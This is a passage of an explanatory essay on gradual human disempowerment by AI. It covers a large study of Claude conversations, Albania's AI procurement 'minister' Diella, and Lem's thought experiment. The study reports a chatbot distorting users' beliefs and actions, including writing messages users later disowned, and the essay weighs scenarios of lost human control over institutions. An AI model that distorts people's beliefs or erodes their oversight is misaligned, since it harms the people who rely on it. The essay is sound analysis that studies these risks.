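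AI advisers might also help if everyone had one that reliably served his interests and could warn him that he was losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues include such advisers among their remedies, but they insist that making each system serve its user isn't enough. In the town of 1,000, for example, an adviser that faithfully served one resident would tell him to delegate. The advisers could do better by negotiating a binding agreement among all the residents, which would leave each of them 10 better off than if everyone delegated. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI would make large agreements easier to reach and enforce, including between rival countries.

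*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several gradual scenarios for a different assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and functioning courts. If disempowerment damaged these, it would slow the AI progress that causes it. This is a serious difficulty for scenarios in which society decays until it collapses. It is less of a problem for relative disempowerment, in which the factories and courts work better than ever but are no longer under human control.

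### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of individual delegation so far. It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

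Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, or that his value judgements or actions don't reflect his own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is no less empowered. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for potential distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions, each on a scale from "none" to "severe".

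Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and for instructions on when to send them.

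The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once and wrote that the words weren't really theirs. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Their case is close to unknowing concealment on a small scale, because neither they nor, as far as anyone can tell, the chatbot recognised what had happened.

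In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people giving ratings may have changed, so the trend doesn't show that the chatbot became worse. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the idea that people hand over decisions willingly. An Anthropic model trained to predict which answers people prefer neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

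The exact rates are uncertain. The rating model came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and the model could call a moderate case severe and still be within one level. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study can also undercount harm, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. It covers only one company's chatbot, and because it examines each conversation separately, it can't show whether someone gradually stops making their own decisions.

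It is even further from measuring influence over institutions. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote and strike as effectively as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, which their data don't test: people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if what they produce no longer reflects their values.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to come much closer to Lem's thought experiment when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a program with a woman's face and traditional dress, as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website for official documents. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama as saying that Diella "has no personal interests", and reports that the opposition called the appointment ridiculous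 and unconstitutional. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Rama said that Diella would award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

Having no personal interests is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since Lem's ruler has none either. The more immediate question in Albania was who controlled the program. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by the investigative journalism network of that name that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further and called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, and Sula's charge is one journalist's accusation. But both concern people using the machine to control others, which Wiener had thought a greater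 danger than the machine itself.

Diella's authority seems to have been much smaller than its title implied. MIR Online noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister named the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year, which suggests that it was not yet routine. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella also presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video, a task that a spokesman could have done.

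Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle some procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes his assurance that the process won't be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns can check it by hand. If the government keeps this promise, manual checks will be a better safeguard than Lem's board in one respect, because a company that loses a tender knows that it has lost and has a strong motive to read the file. The checks would be weaker against a requirement that discouraged small companies from bidding at all, because those companies may not know there is anything to complain about.

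### Which account fits current practice

Kulveit and colleagues describe current practice better than the idea of a single machine ruler does. No country has put a machine in charge of its economy, and even Albania's AI minister seems to be mainly a new name for software that assists officials. People are instead delegating many separate tasks, openly and for their own convenience. Petrol stations buy pricing software and social media companies automate their feeds for equally ordinary reasons. The evidence for this delegation is much stronger than the evidence for the paper's conclusion that it can lead people to lose influence over their institutions. The Claude study and the Albanian case both concern delegation, and neither shows such a loss.

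Lem also describes a kind of harm that people would fail to resist even if they kept all their bargaining power. If a tooth medicine and a baldness medicine together lowered fertility, none of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose would necessarily change. People might still earn most of the national income, write most of the books and understand every law.

Spreading decisions across many systems could also make such a harm harder to find. One company's program might promote the tooth medicine and another's the baldness medicine, each only to increase sales. Neither program would be trying to lower births, as Lem's ruler is, so a harmful combination would be less likely to spread. But Lem's ruler collects figures for the whole country and has to report the correlation between the medicines and lower births to its board. Two companies that kept their sales records private might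 never discover that correlation, and a public statistics office could do so only if it had the power to demand both companies' records and link them to births.
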